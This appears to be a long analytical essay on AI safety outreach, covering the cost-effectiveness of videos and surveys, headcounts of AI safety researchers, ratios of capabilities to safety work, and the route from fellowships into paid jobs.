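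Estimates of cost-effectiveness depend heavily on the weights and on the definition of cost, as Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account shows. He posted clips about AI safety almost daily, and by his own count people watched them for 4.15 million minutes in 13 weeks. Abramovitch and Chen's first estimate had been roughly ten times too low. They valued his time at $2,000 a week, the rate he had requested in a grant application, or $26,000 in total. That works out to about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar before any weighting.

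Abramovitch and Chen gave the account a combined weight of 0.1, because they thought people scrolling through TikTok were a poor audience and short clips of other people's interviews conveyed little. Trazzi proposed a weight of about 1.01 (3 × 0.45 × 0.75). He also objected that his grant had so far covered only four weeks, or $8,000. Abramovitch replied that unpaid work still has a cost, since a creator can't work for nothing indefinitely.

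| Cost | Combined weight | Weighted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | 0.1 | 16 |
| $26,000 | 1.01 | 162 |
| $8,000 | 0.1 | 52 |
| $8,000 | 1.01 | 525 |

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. The same TikTok account is therefore either a poor use of money or one of the best, depending on two judgements about which reasonable people disagree. Trazzi has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but the lower ones also rest on personal opinion.

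The order of the other channels changes just as easily with the scoring method. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, largely because everyone in an informal survey of about 50 people named him first when asked about AI safety YouTubers. Most of those people were at social gatherings in San Francisco, where many already follow the subject. The audience of Rational Animations, an animation studio that has received about $4.4 million in grants, got a weight of 4. The same weight would have cut Miles's score by two-thirds. When channels are ranked by views per dollar alone, Trazzi's TikTok account comes first with 217, AI in Context comes second with 36, and Miles drops to seventh with 7.

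Even the basic data were uncertain. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had been watched for 31.6 million minutes, at a cost of $1 million including the value of his time. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, that his own channel had actually been watched for 46.4 million minutes, and that his appearances on the channel Computerphile had added an estimated 97.3 million. His numbers raise the estimate from about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar to about 479, before any weighting.

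Almost any successful video gets more viewing time per dollar than advertising. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is 7.5 minutes of viewing per dollar. 80,000 Hours calculates that its first video cost 11 cents per hour watched and its second 39 cents, or about 545 and 154 minutes per dollar. But advertisers know roughly what they will get, whereas most new channels fail, and averages from established channels leave out those failures. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, proposed a fellowship for 20 emerging creators on the grounds that video yields about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, but there is no particular reason to expect beginners to do that well.

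A more basic problem is that viewing time is only a means to an end. One person watching for an hour counts the same as 60 people watching for a minute each, although a minute may be enough to make someone aware of the problem and a full hour may lead them to change career. 80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. At the bottom of that range, the equivalent of an hour of reading would cost $33 through the first video and $117 through the second. 80,000 Hours still considers that acceptable, but admits that it has little information about who is watching or whether they behave differently afterwards.

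Judging videos by the actions they prompt, rather than by viewing time, can reverse their ranking. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views but reportedly produced far fewer emails, or less than one per 700 views. The larger video was clearly the better investment by viewing time but a much worse one by emails. Emails are an imperfect measure too, since 2,000 of them spread over hundreds of constituencies is only a few each.

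### What Wilson's readers reported

Surveys can measure what people think more directly than view counts can, if researchers ask the right question. For his pilot, Wilson paid 80 Americans a total of $125.71 and recruited 20 friends and family members. Each participant read one of four texts, which took about three minutes on average, and then reported how it had affected their concern about catastrophic AI risks and their support for federal regulation. The texts covered experts' fears, AI's tendency to take its goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. Of the 100 readers, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who were "much more" concerned, and about 80% reported more support for regulation.

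The friends and relatives can't explain the result, because even if all 20 of them said they were more concerned, so did at least 59 of the 80 strangers, or 74%. The weakness is in the question. Wilson did not measure anybody's concern before the reading, so he relied on people's own sense of having changed. A reader who was already worried may say "more concerned" to mean that she agrees with the text, or because she thinks it is the expected answer. AI Impacts avoided this problem by asking for a probability before and after the reading, and most of its readers did not change theirs.

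A control group would have helped to separate these possibilities. If people who spent three minutes reading about an unrelated subject, such as bridge maintenance, had also reported more concern about AI, the wording of the question would account for part of the 79%. Without a control group, the pilot shows that most readers were willing to say a short text had made them more concerned, and that few found it so absurd that it put them off. It can't show how large the change was or how long it lasted.

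Wilson could compare the four texts fairly, because he assigned them at random and any urge to please him should have affected all four groups alike. The story about gradual loss of control did best, but with 25 readers per text the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.18). He also reports an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228, and mistakenly takes it as evidence that the reading moderately shifted people's concern. Here, f measures how much the four groups differed from one another: f = √(1.67 × 3/96) ≈ 0.228, where 1.67 is the ratio of the variation between the groups to the variation within them. If all four texts had greatly increased every reader's concern by the same amount, f would have been zero.

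### Whether to address the public or a few officials

Some people in the field think it is losing the public argument because of its own habits. Its writing is often very long, and one reader received nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words each. When the title of the 2025 book gave campaigners a memorable slogan, many researchers responded with qualifications, and these critics say the public concluded that the matter was complicated and probably less worrying than it sounded. They want campaigners to get people's attention with a frightening message and add the details later. They also complain that popular videos seldom end with a political request, and 80,000 Hours admits that it wants viewers to do something but isn't sure what.

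The Siliconversations video supports the complaint about missing requests, but the case for exaggerating first is weaker. In a September 2025 post, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argued against trying to create a popular movement. He considers the credibility of the field's experts and broad if vague public support for regulation to be among its main strengths, and fears that a badly run campaign would damage both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes, such as a ban on data centres.

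Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cites data centres' water use as an example of a subject on which the field and other critics of AI can't agree. One of the most successful videos from Plz Don't Kill Us, with more than 6 million views, debunked misinformation about this water use. The success of an accurate video counts against the idea that only exaggeration spreads, but people who oppose a data centre because of its water use are unlikely to have felt that the video's maker was on their side.

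Those who prefer small audiences say the most useful conversations have not yet happened. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That estimate is a guess, but the paper also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned a takeover, and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers and ordinary people have not heard of the danger, while policy organisations act as if people already know about it and need careful persuasion. He designed ControlAI's plan, which is to tell lawmakers about extinction directly.

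Alfour's diagnosis from February 2026 now fits lawmakers better than the public, most of whom tell pollsters they are worried. Officials can also ask questions, so a precise argument loses less in a meeting than in a headline. Reaching a small audience costs less too. The $174,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on its second video would pay for a good deal of preparation and travel for campaigners to meet a few hundred officials in person.

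Persuading an official is not enough if voting for a bill would end her career. Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that organised groups of voters will determine what the law contains. He thinks arguments about safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless the field allies itself with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance or their children. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) draws a similar lesson from SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed to become law in 2024, arguing that campaigners made concessions to the companies and got nothing in return.

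Political scientists disagree about how much voters' opinions affect policy. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* contrasts work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that economic elites dominate American policy, with work by Paul Burstein, who found that public opinion influences policy, and more so when an issue is salient. If Burstein is right, a campaign that makes people worry about AI without making it a priority for them will achieve little. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation so far.

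Campaigners can try to reach more than one audience. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners benefited from using a mix of tactics toward a shared goal. Her example was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The protests were unpopular but made insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes as a model the campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on Parliament with growing popular support. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, twenty years after campaigners formed their committee, and many people in AI safety do not expect to have that long.

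## How many people work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. In the most detailed public count, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The total ranges from a few small groups under the strictest definition of the field to several thousand people under looser ones. Anyone studying whether public attention brings people into the field has to use the same definition throughout, because a change of definition between counts can look like growth.

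### How the count works

Stephen McAleese produced both figures and published the later one in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many people each employs, counts only the share who work on safety, and adds up the results. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so a university centre with 40 staff who spend a quarter of their time on AI safety would add ten.

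He keeps two lists. One covers technical AI safety, the scientific and engineering part of the field, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. Its largest entries are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40, and more than half the entries have five FTEs or fewer. The other list covers policy, governance and advocacy, and adds about 500 FTEs. Its largest entries are the European Union's AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40.

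Governments have become major employers in the field. The British institute (75 FTEs across both lists), the EU's office and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10) together account for 135 FTEs, about one in eight. All three date from 2023 or 2024.

The totals are less exact than they look. McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications. He calls each final number "an intuitive guess". One reader noticed that he had listed the same organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

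### How fast the field has grown

The usual formula for annual growth is (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1/years) − 1. For technical work, (600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 gives 26% a year. The same calculation gives 71% for other work and 40% for the whole field.

The 71% is almost certainly too high, because McAleese's two lists cover different things. For example, he eventually counted four FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022, and 25 in 2025. Someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would be about six, so the number of relevant people may have barely changed. The 2025 list also includes campaigners, such as 20 FTEs at PauseAI, whereas the 2022 figure was for researchers.

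The 2025 list gives the year each organisation was founded, which allows a rough check of growth. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in its published table, 294 are at organisations that existed in 2022. If those organisations had the same number of staff then as in 2025, non-technical work grew by only 18% a year. Of the 604 technical FTEs, 386 are at organisations that existed in 2022, which implies growth of 16% a year on the same assumption.

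| | 2022 count | 2025 count | Annual growth between the counts | Annual growth using only the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 16% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 17% |

The last column is probably too low, because many of these organisations have hired people since 2022. Technical growth could be higher than 26% a year, because the 2022 total included about 80 people from outside the listed organisations and the 2025 list has no such group. McAleese found those 80 by going through the authors on a website for alignment research. Without them, technical work grew from 220 to 600 FTEs, or 40% a year. The data are therefore consistent with anything from steady expansion to a near tripling in three years.

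McAleese also fitted curves to the figures for 2010 to 2025 and found annual growth of 21% for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. But he fitted a straight line to the non-technical figures, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

Readers also questioned McAleese's figures for earlier years. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 researchers, while the model gives about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. His model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as early as 2010.

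Another reader saw that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the earlier analysis to over 100 in the later one. This reader suspected that each new search finds people who have been working on safety for years, so the true current number may be 50% to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had listed more organisations but had also changed his model, having previously assumed that each one began with a single person and grew steadily. Only the added organisations are evidence that the earlier analysis missed people.

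In the graphs, growth appears to level off in 2025. McAleese explained that he had collected the data in September, before the year was over. This can't fully explain it, because his technical list has 15 organisations founded in 2024 and only five founded in 2025, a rate that would give about seven for the full year. But young organisations are also harder to find, so the levelling off is weak evidence of a real slowdown.

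Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. If the total grew by 17% to 40%, it would have reached roughly 1,300 to 1,500 by September.

### Who is missing from the list

One commenter objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations and so missed much of the field. The list gives ten technical FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, but the commenter, who works there, put the number at about 18. Many other academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation with "safety" in its name. Some staff at the listed organisations do unrelated work, but the commenter expected the omissions to outweigh this.

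McAleese agreed and said he might add a category for people elsewhere. He gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between measuring what language models can do and developing new alignment methods. The count misses this person, although half of their work is on safety. The commenter replied that it also misses people who work only on safety but don't use that label.

Company staff are hard to count for similar reasons. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than the 30 listed. McAleese had estimated the size of these teams partly from their published research, and counted only people who work full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally. He acknowledged that many other employees may contribute occasionally.

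The list also appears to leave out much of the work done in China. Its Chinese entries add up to about 45 FTEs, or 4% of the total. But the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, reports on its *AI safety* page that 12% of the world's English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had an author at a Chinese organisation, compared with 21% for the United States. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period, and America's by 66%. These shares use a much broader definition of safety than McAleese's, so they don't show how many people he missed.

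80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, counting researchers at companies and universities, according to the website *Safety Research & Resources*. The organisation's 2022 estimate was about 300, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 100 and 1,500.

### Whose work counts

People can agree on what a researcher does and still disagree about whether it is alignment. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett argued in *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They could name only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation. They wrote that most other people in the field help indirectly by measuring what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy or finding ways to contain systems that may be misaligned.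 They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

One commenter said that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This figure includes researchers who study how to supervise very capable systems or how a model's training affects its behaviour in new situations. Most of them experiment on existing models.

They disagree mainly about whether lessons from those experiments will apply to superintelligence. Sceptics argue that the easiest methods to develop today depend on the model being weak, for instance because a person can still check its answers. The commenter thought many of the lessons would still apply, and that people may only need to align systems slightly more capable than themselves at first. Another participant similarly distinguished methods that would work at any level of capability from methods that only have to work for the earliest superintelligent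 systems, which could then help align their successors.

The field is tiny by the stricter standard. McAleese lists four full-time equivalents (FTEs) at the Alignment Research Center. A large part of his 600 technical FTEs could qualify under the looser standard. If one recruiter says that almost nobody works on alignment and another says that hundreds do, they may be applying different standards to the same people.

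### Safety's share of research papers

Researchers can count papers more reliably than they can count people, because conferences publish lists of the papers they accept. But researchers still have to decide which papers are about safety, and three recent studies used very different criteria.

| Study | Earlier count | Count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 48 papers in 2022 (1.0%) | 744 (6.1%) |
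| *Whose Safety?* (2026) | 34 papers in 2020 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| *Brainrot* (2026) | About 600 papers in 2022 (9%) | Over 2,000 (about 12%) |

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. *Whose Safety?* adds other conferences, including three on AI ethics. *Brainrot* covers the same three conferences and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its largest safety topic is "information hazards", which usually refers to leaks of private or dangerous information.

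The definition of AI safety affects the measured growth rate as well as the total. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share of papers rose sixfold under the first study's narrow definition, but only by about a third under the broad definition in *Brainrot*. The broad definition includes topics that were already popular in 2022, so the share it measures had less room to grow.

The first study also found that 999 of the 11,979 papers (8.3%) at the two 2026 conferences that had taken place were about safety.

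From 2022 to 2025, the number of these papers rose more than 15-fold, while McAleese's count of technical FTEs doubled. Researchers are unlikely to have become nearly eight times as productive, even with help from AI systems. Many of the new authors are probably students and academics who aren't on McAleese's list. Some may also be labelling work they would have done anyway as safety research now that the subject is fashionable, and a language model that reads only titles and abstracts could not identify such papers.

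Counts of all published articles are larger still. ETO attributes 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at American organisations. If that is 21% of the total, researchers worldwide published about 56,000 in those six years. Even by ETO's broad definition, safety was a small part of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers articles up to the end of 2023, found that safety research grew rapidly from a very low base.

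The conference figures also offer some evidence on whether safety research draws institutions away from present harms, which experiments on newspaper readers could not test. *Whose Safety?* found that the share of papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% while safety's share grew 13-fold. The growth of safety research therefore did not shrink ethics' share, although ethics might have grown faster without it. Work on racial harm remained rare, accounting for 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning conferences in the study.

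### How many people build AI for each person who makes it safe

Campaigners often say that for every person working on AI safety, 300 work on making AI more capable. Aschenbrenner (2023) popularised the ratio in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, writing that there were "plausibly" 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities and 300 on alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most of the mental work people do.

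Aschenbrenner took the 300 from "a recent post", almost certainly McAleese's 2022 analysis, which gives that figure for technical researchers. The 100,000 was his guess. A single machine-learning conference in 2021 had 30,000 attendees, and he supposed that the whole profession was at least three times as large. But that conference was online, which made it easy to attend, and many attendees would have been students or people who apply AI in other fields.

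Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had also used the figure of 100,000 in a 2022 Twitter thread. He counted only about 100 safety researchers, so his ratio was 1,000 to one. McAleese thought 100,000 was far too high, because he would count people as capabilities researchers only if they advance the state of the art. The famous ratio therefore combines McAleese's count of safety researchers with the 100,000 figure that he rejected.

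The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has produced a better count of AI developers, though only for the United States. It estimated that about 519,000 people there worked in AI development in March 2026. CSET used a computer model to identify jobs that involve designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems. It excluded people who only use AI tools at work, so its figure is smaller than earlier estimates of the AI workforce. The count is still much too broad for this purpose, since it includes engineers who adapt existing models to detect fraud at a bank.

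The ratio changes enormously with the choice of comparison:

| What is compared | Others for each one on safety |
|---|---|
| American AI developers in 2026 and technical safety FTEs worldwide in 2025 | About 860 |
| Aschenbrenner's estimates of researchers worldwide, 2023 | About 330 |
| His 100,000 and McAleese's 600 technical FTEs in 2025 | About 170 |
| Staff at AI companies, March 2026 | About 28 |
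| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | About 16 |
| Papers at two machine-learning conferences, 2026 | About 11 |

The figure for company staff comes from a newspaper columnist's rough tally in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which reportedly put safety staff at 3.4% of the total. Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. It was unclear which jobs she counted as safety work, and removing abusive content from a chatbot is very different from alignment research. The 3.4% is also an average across companies that differ widely, with reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at Elon Musk's company xAI. McAleese's lists include 25 FTEs at OpenAI, about an eighth of the reported number, and hiring in the months between the two counts is unlikely to explain the gap.

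Computing power is scarce in AI research, so how a company allocates it gives some indication of its priorities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish this information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of 6% for 13 to 20 July. That week may not be typical. Training a large model also takes far more computing power than most safety experiments, so the share of researchers working on safety could be higher than 6%.

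The ratio based on papers probably overstates the relative size of safety research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide their safety research, so less of the capabilities research appears at conferences.

It is also unclear whether the gap between the numbers of capabilities and safety researchers is widening. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the 21% McAleese had found for technical safety researchers. But estimates of that rate since 2022 range from 16% to 40%, so safety could be falling behind or keeping pace. Safety has been catching up in the number of published papers.

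A ratio also can't show how many safety researchers would be enough. McAleese compared the field with other large technical projects, using rough figures from ChatGPT. The Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000, while the Apollo programme employed some 400,000 people. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader answered that having too few would be much worse than having too many. The Human Genome Project is also an imperfect comparison because its researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, while alignment researchers still disagree about whose work addresses the problem.

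## What turns interest into researchers, and what stops it

Most AI safety training programmes have far more applicants than places, so enough people have already heard of the field to fill them. MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 round. More publicity would probably add few junior technical researchers unless somebody also paid for more training places and jobs. It could do more to bring in senior scientists, managers and policy specialists, whom employers struggle to find.

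The complaint about awareness was more convincing in 2022, when *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* made it. Around that time, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*. By 2025, about two-thirds of the experts in Field's survey knew something about the alignment problem beyond its name, though the two samples differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

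### From hearing of the problem to training for it

Few people in the field credit the news with bringing them there. In 2023 the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes, mostly from AI. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a March 2026 post by a member of its staff, reports that university groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with 20%, effective altruism conferences with 12% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 11%. No newspaper or television programme was among the common answers.

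Coefficient Giving chose the respondents and was partly evaluating its own grants to many of these groups. The survey also came too early to include many people who first heard of the problem during the publicity of 2023. Still, respondents answered in their own words and could have named an article or a documentary.

An earlier 2020 survey by the same organisation asked how people had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, such as existential risk. A friend, partner or other personal contact played a part in 36% of 217 cases. The median respondent was 20 when they first heard of the ideas, and the median year was 2015. The organisation first noticed most of them in 2017 or later, which suggests that a few years usually pass between hearing of the ideas and doing work that others notice.

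Marius Hobbhahn took even longer. Somebody gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, began a doctorate in machine learning, and started safety research on the side in 2022. He joined MATS early the next year and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If his career is at all typical, most people who first heard of the problem in September 2026 will not appear in counts of safety researchers for years.

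Another person in the post's case studies decided at school that human-level AI was coming and that somebody had to make sure it went well. He didn't know anyone was working on this until he met some of them at university. Campaigns that describe the danger without mentioning the work don't help people like him, who are already concerned but don't know the field exists.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of people who hear the argument for AI safety take it seriously enough to train in the field. People who do train generally want to continue. Of 61 people who answered a survey about an introductory AI safety course, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next.

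### Getting a fellowship

A fellowship is a selective training programme, usually of a few months, and has become the normal way into technical AI safety. MATS's figures show where applicants drop out:

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
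| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and then scored the remaining applications. MATS used the scores to reduce the pool to a size its mentors could review, so the 1,187 people cut at that point were not necessarily unsuitable. The mentors ranked 189 people, and 63 of them went on a waiting list. With enough places, MATS might have taken up to 50% more fellows from this pool, although some mentors may have ranked people only as reserves.

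Other programmes are even harder to enter. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports that Anthropic's fellowship took 32 of more than 2,000 applicants in autumn 2025, or less than 1.6%. It also says, based on anecdotal impressions, that the typical person who gets a full-time paid fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or done something equivalent. Someone who has just become interested in AI safety through a video is far from meeting that standard.

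Low acceptance rates slightly exaggerate how hard it is to get into a programme, because people apply to several. Someone with a 5% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 40% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The true chance is lower, because the same weakness will often count against an applicant at every programme.

Applying also takes time. One applicant spent 22 hours on MATS's winter 2026 round, four of them on the general form, and received no offer, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). If each of the 2,077 people who received no offer in the summer spent only four hours applying, they spent about 8,300 hours in total, or roughly four years of full-time work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that programmes should at least send rejection letters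 that point people to other routes.

An April 2026 analysis of the field's hiring needs found the same pressure across the whole field, with many fellowships accepting under 3% of applicants. It also found that many took fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that the number of places isn't the only limit. There may have been too few good applicants. Some programmes may also have turned away people who could have filled their empty places, because reviewers who face thousands of applications can give each one very little time, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

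People in the field also disagree about what "good enough" means. A recruiter at another organisation complained that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS organiser disagreed, replying that the fellows' technical ability had consistently improved and that most mentors cared mainly about whether fellows could do research. If the recruiter is even partly right, some people now enter AI safety because it is interesting, well-supported machine learning work, and warnings about AI risk have little to do with their decision.

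### From a fellowship to a paid post

The April analysis forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish in 2026, about twice the number of people the whole field employed full-time in September 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because some fellowships are remote and part-time. One of these, SPAR, accepted about 300 people in a single round. If a typical fellow worked half-time for ten weeks, 2,250 fellows would be equivalent to about 216 people working full-time for a year (2,250 × 0.5 × 10/52). Many people also complete one fellowship to qualify for a better one, and anyone who finishes two in a year is counted twice.

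Even so, the number of fellows is hard to reconcile with what programmes report about their alumni. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, and 80% of 2,250 fellows would be 1,800 people. But at recent growth rates, the field would have added only about 200 to 400 full-time workers in the year to September 2026. Replacing people who leave creates some more openings, but surely not 1,400.

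Several things could explain the gap. MATS is unusually prestigious, so its alumni probably find work more easily than people from a short online course. Some fellows already had jobs in the field, and others go on to universities and companies that the headcount covers badly. The alumni data may also be too favourable. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 alumni of several programmes and found that most of those who worked in AI safety were at non-profits. It could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left for unrelated jobs have less reason to mention it. It also relied on quick subjective judgements about whose work counted as safety.

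AI safety employers receive plenty of applications, yet some posts stay empty for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters, found that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who immediately looked qualified, while another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

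Employers may leave a post empty because they fear hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A bad appointment can do a lot of damage in an organisation of five people, but eight months without a manager is also a serious loss if its leaders believe that dangerous AI may be only a few years away.

### When publicity adds researchers

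A simple model helps to show when more applicants lead to more researchers:

yearly entrants = the smallest of (qualified applicants, supervised training places, funded posts)

The invented numbers below show a publicity campaign that raises the number of qualified applicants by half in two imaginary fields.

| | Few applicants: before | Few applicants: after | Few posts: before | Few posts: after |
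|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Supervised training places | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Funded posts | 400 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| New researchers | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The campaign adds 100 researchers where applicants are scarce, but none where jobs are scarce. In that case, the number of qualified people left without a job rises from 700 to 1,200. Employers might choose slightly better people from the larger pool, but only if they can tell who is better. Adding 100 training places wouldn't help either, because there would still be only 300 jobs.

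Junior technical work in 2026 looks more like the field with few jobs. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a co-director of MATS estimates that applications from would-be fellows are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, and the number of working researchers by a factor of 1.25. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold in three years while the number of researchers would roughly double. He concludes that the main limits are training programmes and founders of new organisations, and acknowledges a conflict of interest because he runs one of those programmes.

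MATS's published numbers show a smaller gap between growth in applications and growth in the number of researchers. Its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,184 to 2,210 in the two years to summer 2026. That is about 37% a year, still faster than the number of researchers grew.

The usual explanation for the shortage of places is that too few experienced researchers can supervise beginners, but programmes also need money, offices and staff. MATS accepted only 27% of those who offered to be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, though some of the others were presumably unsuitable. It has since begun to expand by running three rounds a year, as it announced when it opened applications for its first autumn round.

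The model is too simple because a field has many kinds of job, each with its own limit. Suppose the imaginary field with few junior posts also has 80 senior vacancies and only 20 people qualified to fill them. Finding another 20 qualified people would add 20 researchers at once, while another thousand students would add none. New senior staff can also supervise beginners. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per round. At that ratio, 20 new mentors would make room for 24 more fellows.

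### Who still needs to hear about the field

Lack of awareness is most likely to be the obstacle among established scientists. Their knowledge is valuable, but few are looking for a fellowship, and many know little about the alignment problem. Learning about it wouldn't necessarily make them change jobs, though. Field's sceptical experts barely changed their views after reading a short warning, and a professor with a laboratory and students has a lot to give up. Offering research money might persuade more of them than an argument would.

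The April analysis found that the field is short of research managers and senior operations staff, the people who run an organisation's hiring, finances and offices. A good hospital administrator who worries about AI may not realise that an AI safety laboratory could use her skills. Publicity about particular jobs would help her more than another warning about extinction.

Those who do find the jobs often struggle to show that they are suitable. In the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that test familiarity with the community more than professional skill. Someone with ten years' experience in product management was told to build a project to show initiative, but couldn't find anyone who could say what kind of project would count. Seven of the 18 professionals had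 come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable.

All 18 interviewees had heard of the field, so these interviews can't show how many suitable people haven't. Among them, hearing of it was not enough. When hiring experienced people, employers could probably gain as much by learning to recognise skills from other industries as by attracting more applicants.

Publicity can't remove some of the barriers to policy work. Many posts require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Even so, 445 people chose the policy and strategy track when they applied to MATS in summer 2026, and 17 (3.8%) received offers. The rate for the experimental research track was 6.4%, though people could choose more than one track. At least a few policy fellowships have had unfilled places, which suggests that applicants often lack the specific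 experience these jobs need. Publicity might therefore help if it is aimed at civil servants rather than students.

Location and friendships also matter. MATS is based mainly in Berkeley and London, and some employers ask candidates to attend several days of in-person tests, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't leave another job. Because so many people learned about the field's ideas through personal contacts, a student in a city with no AI safety group is less likely to hear about a fellowship and has nobody to ask for advice on the application. An online video may introduce her to the field, as a friend might introduce a student at Harvard.

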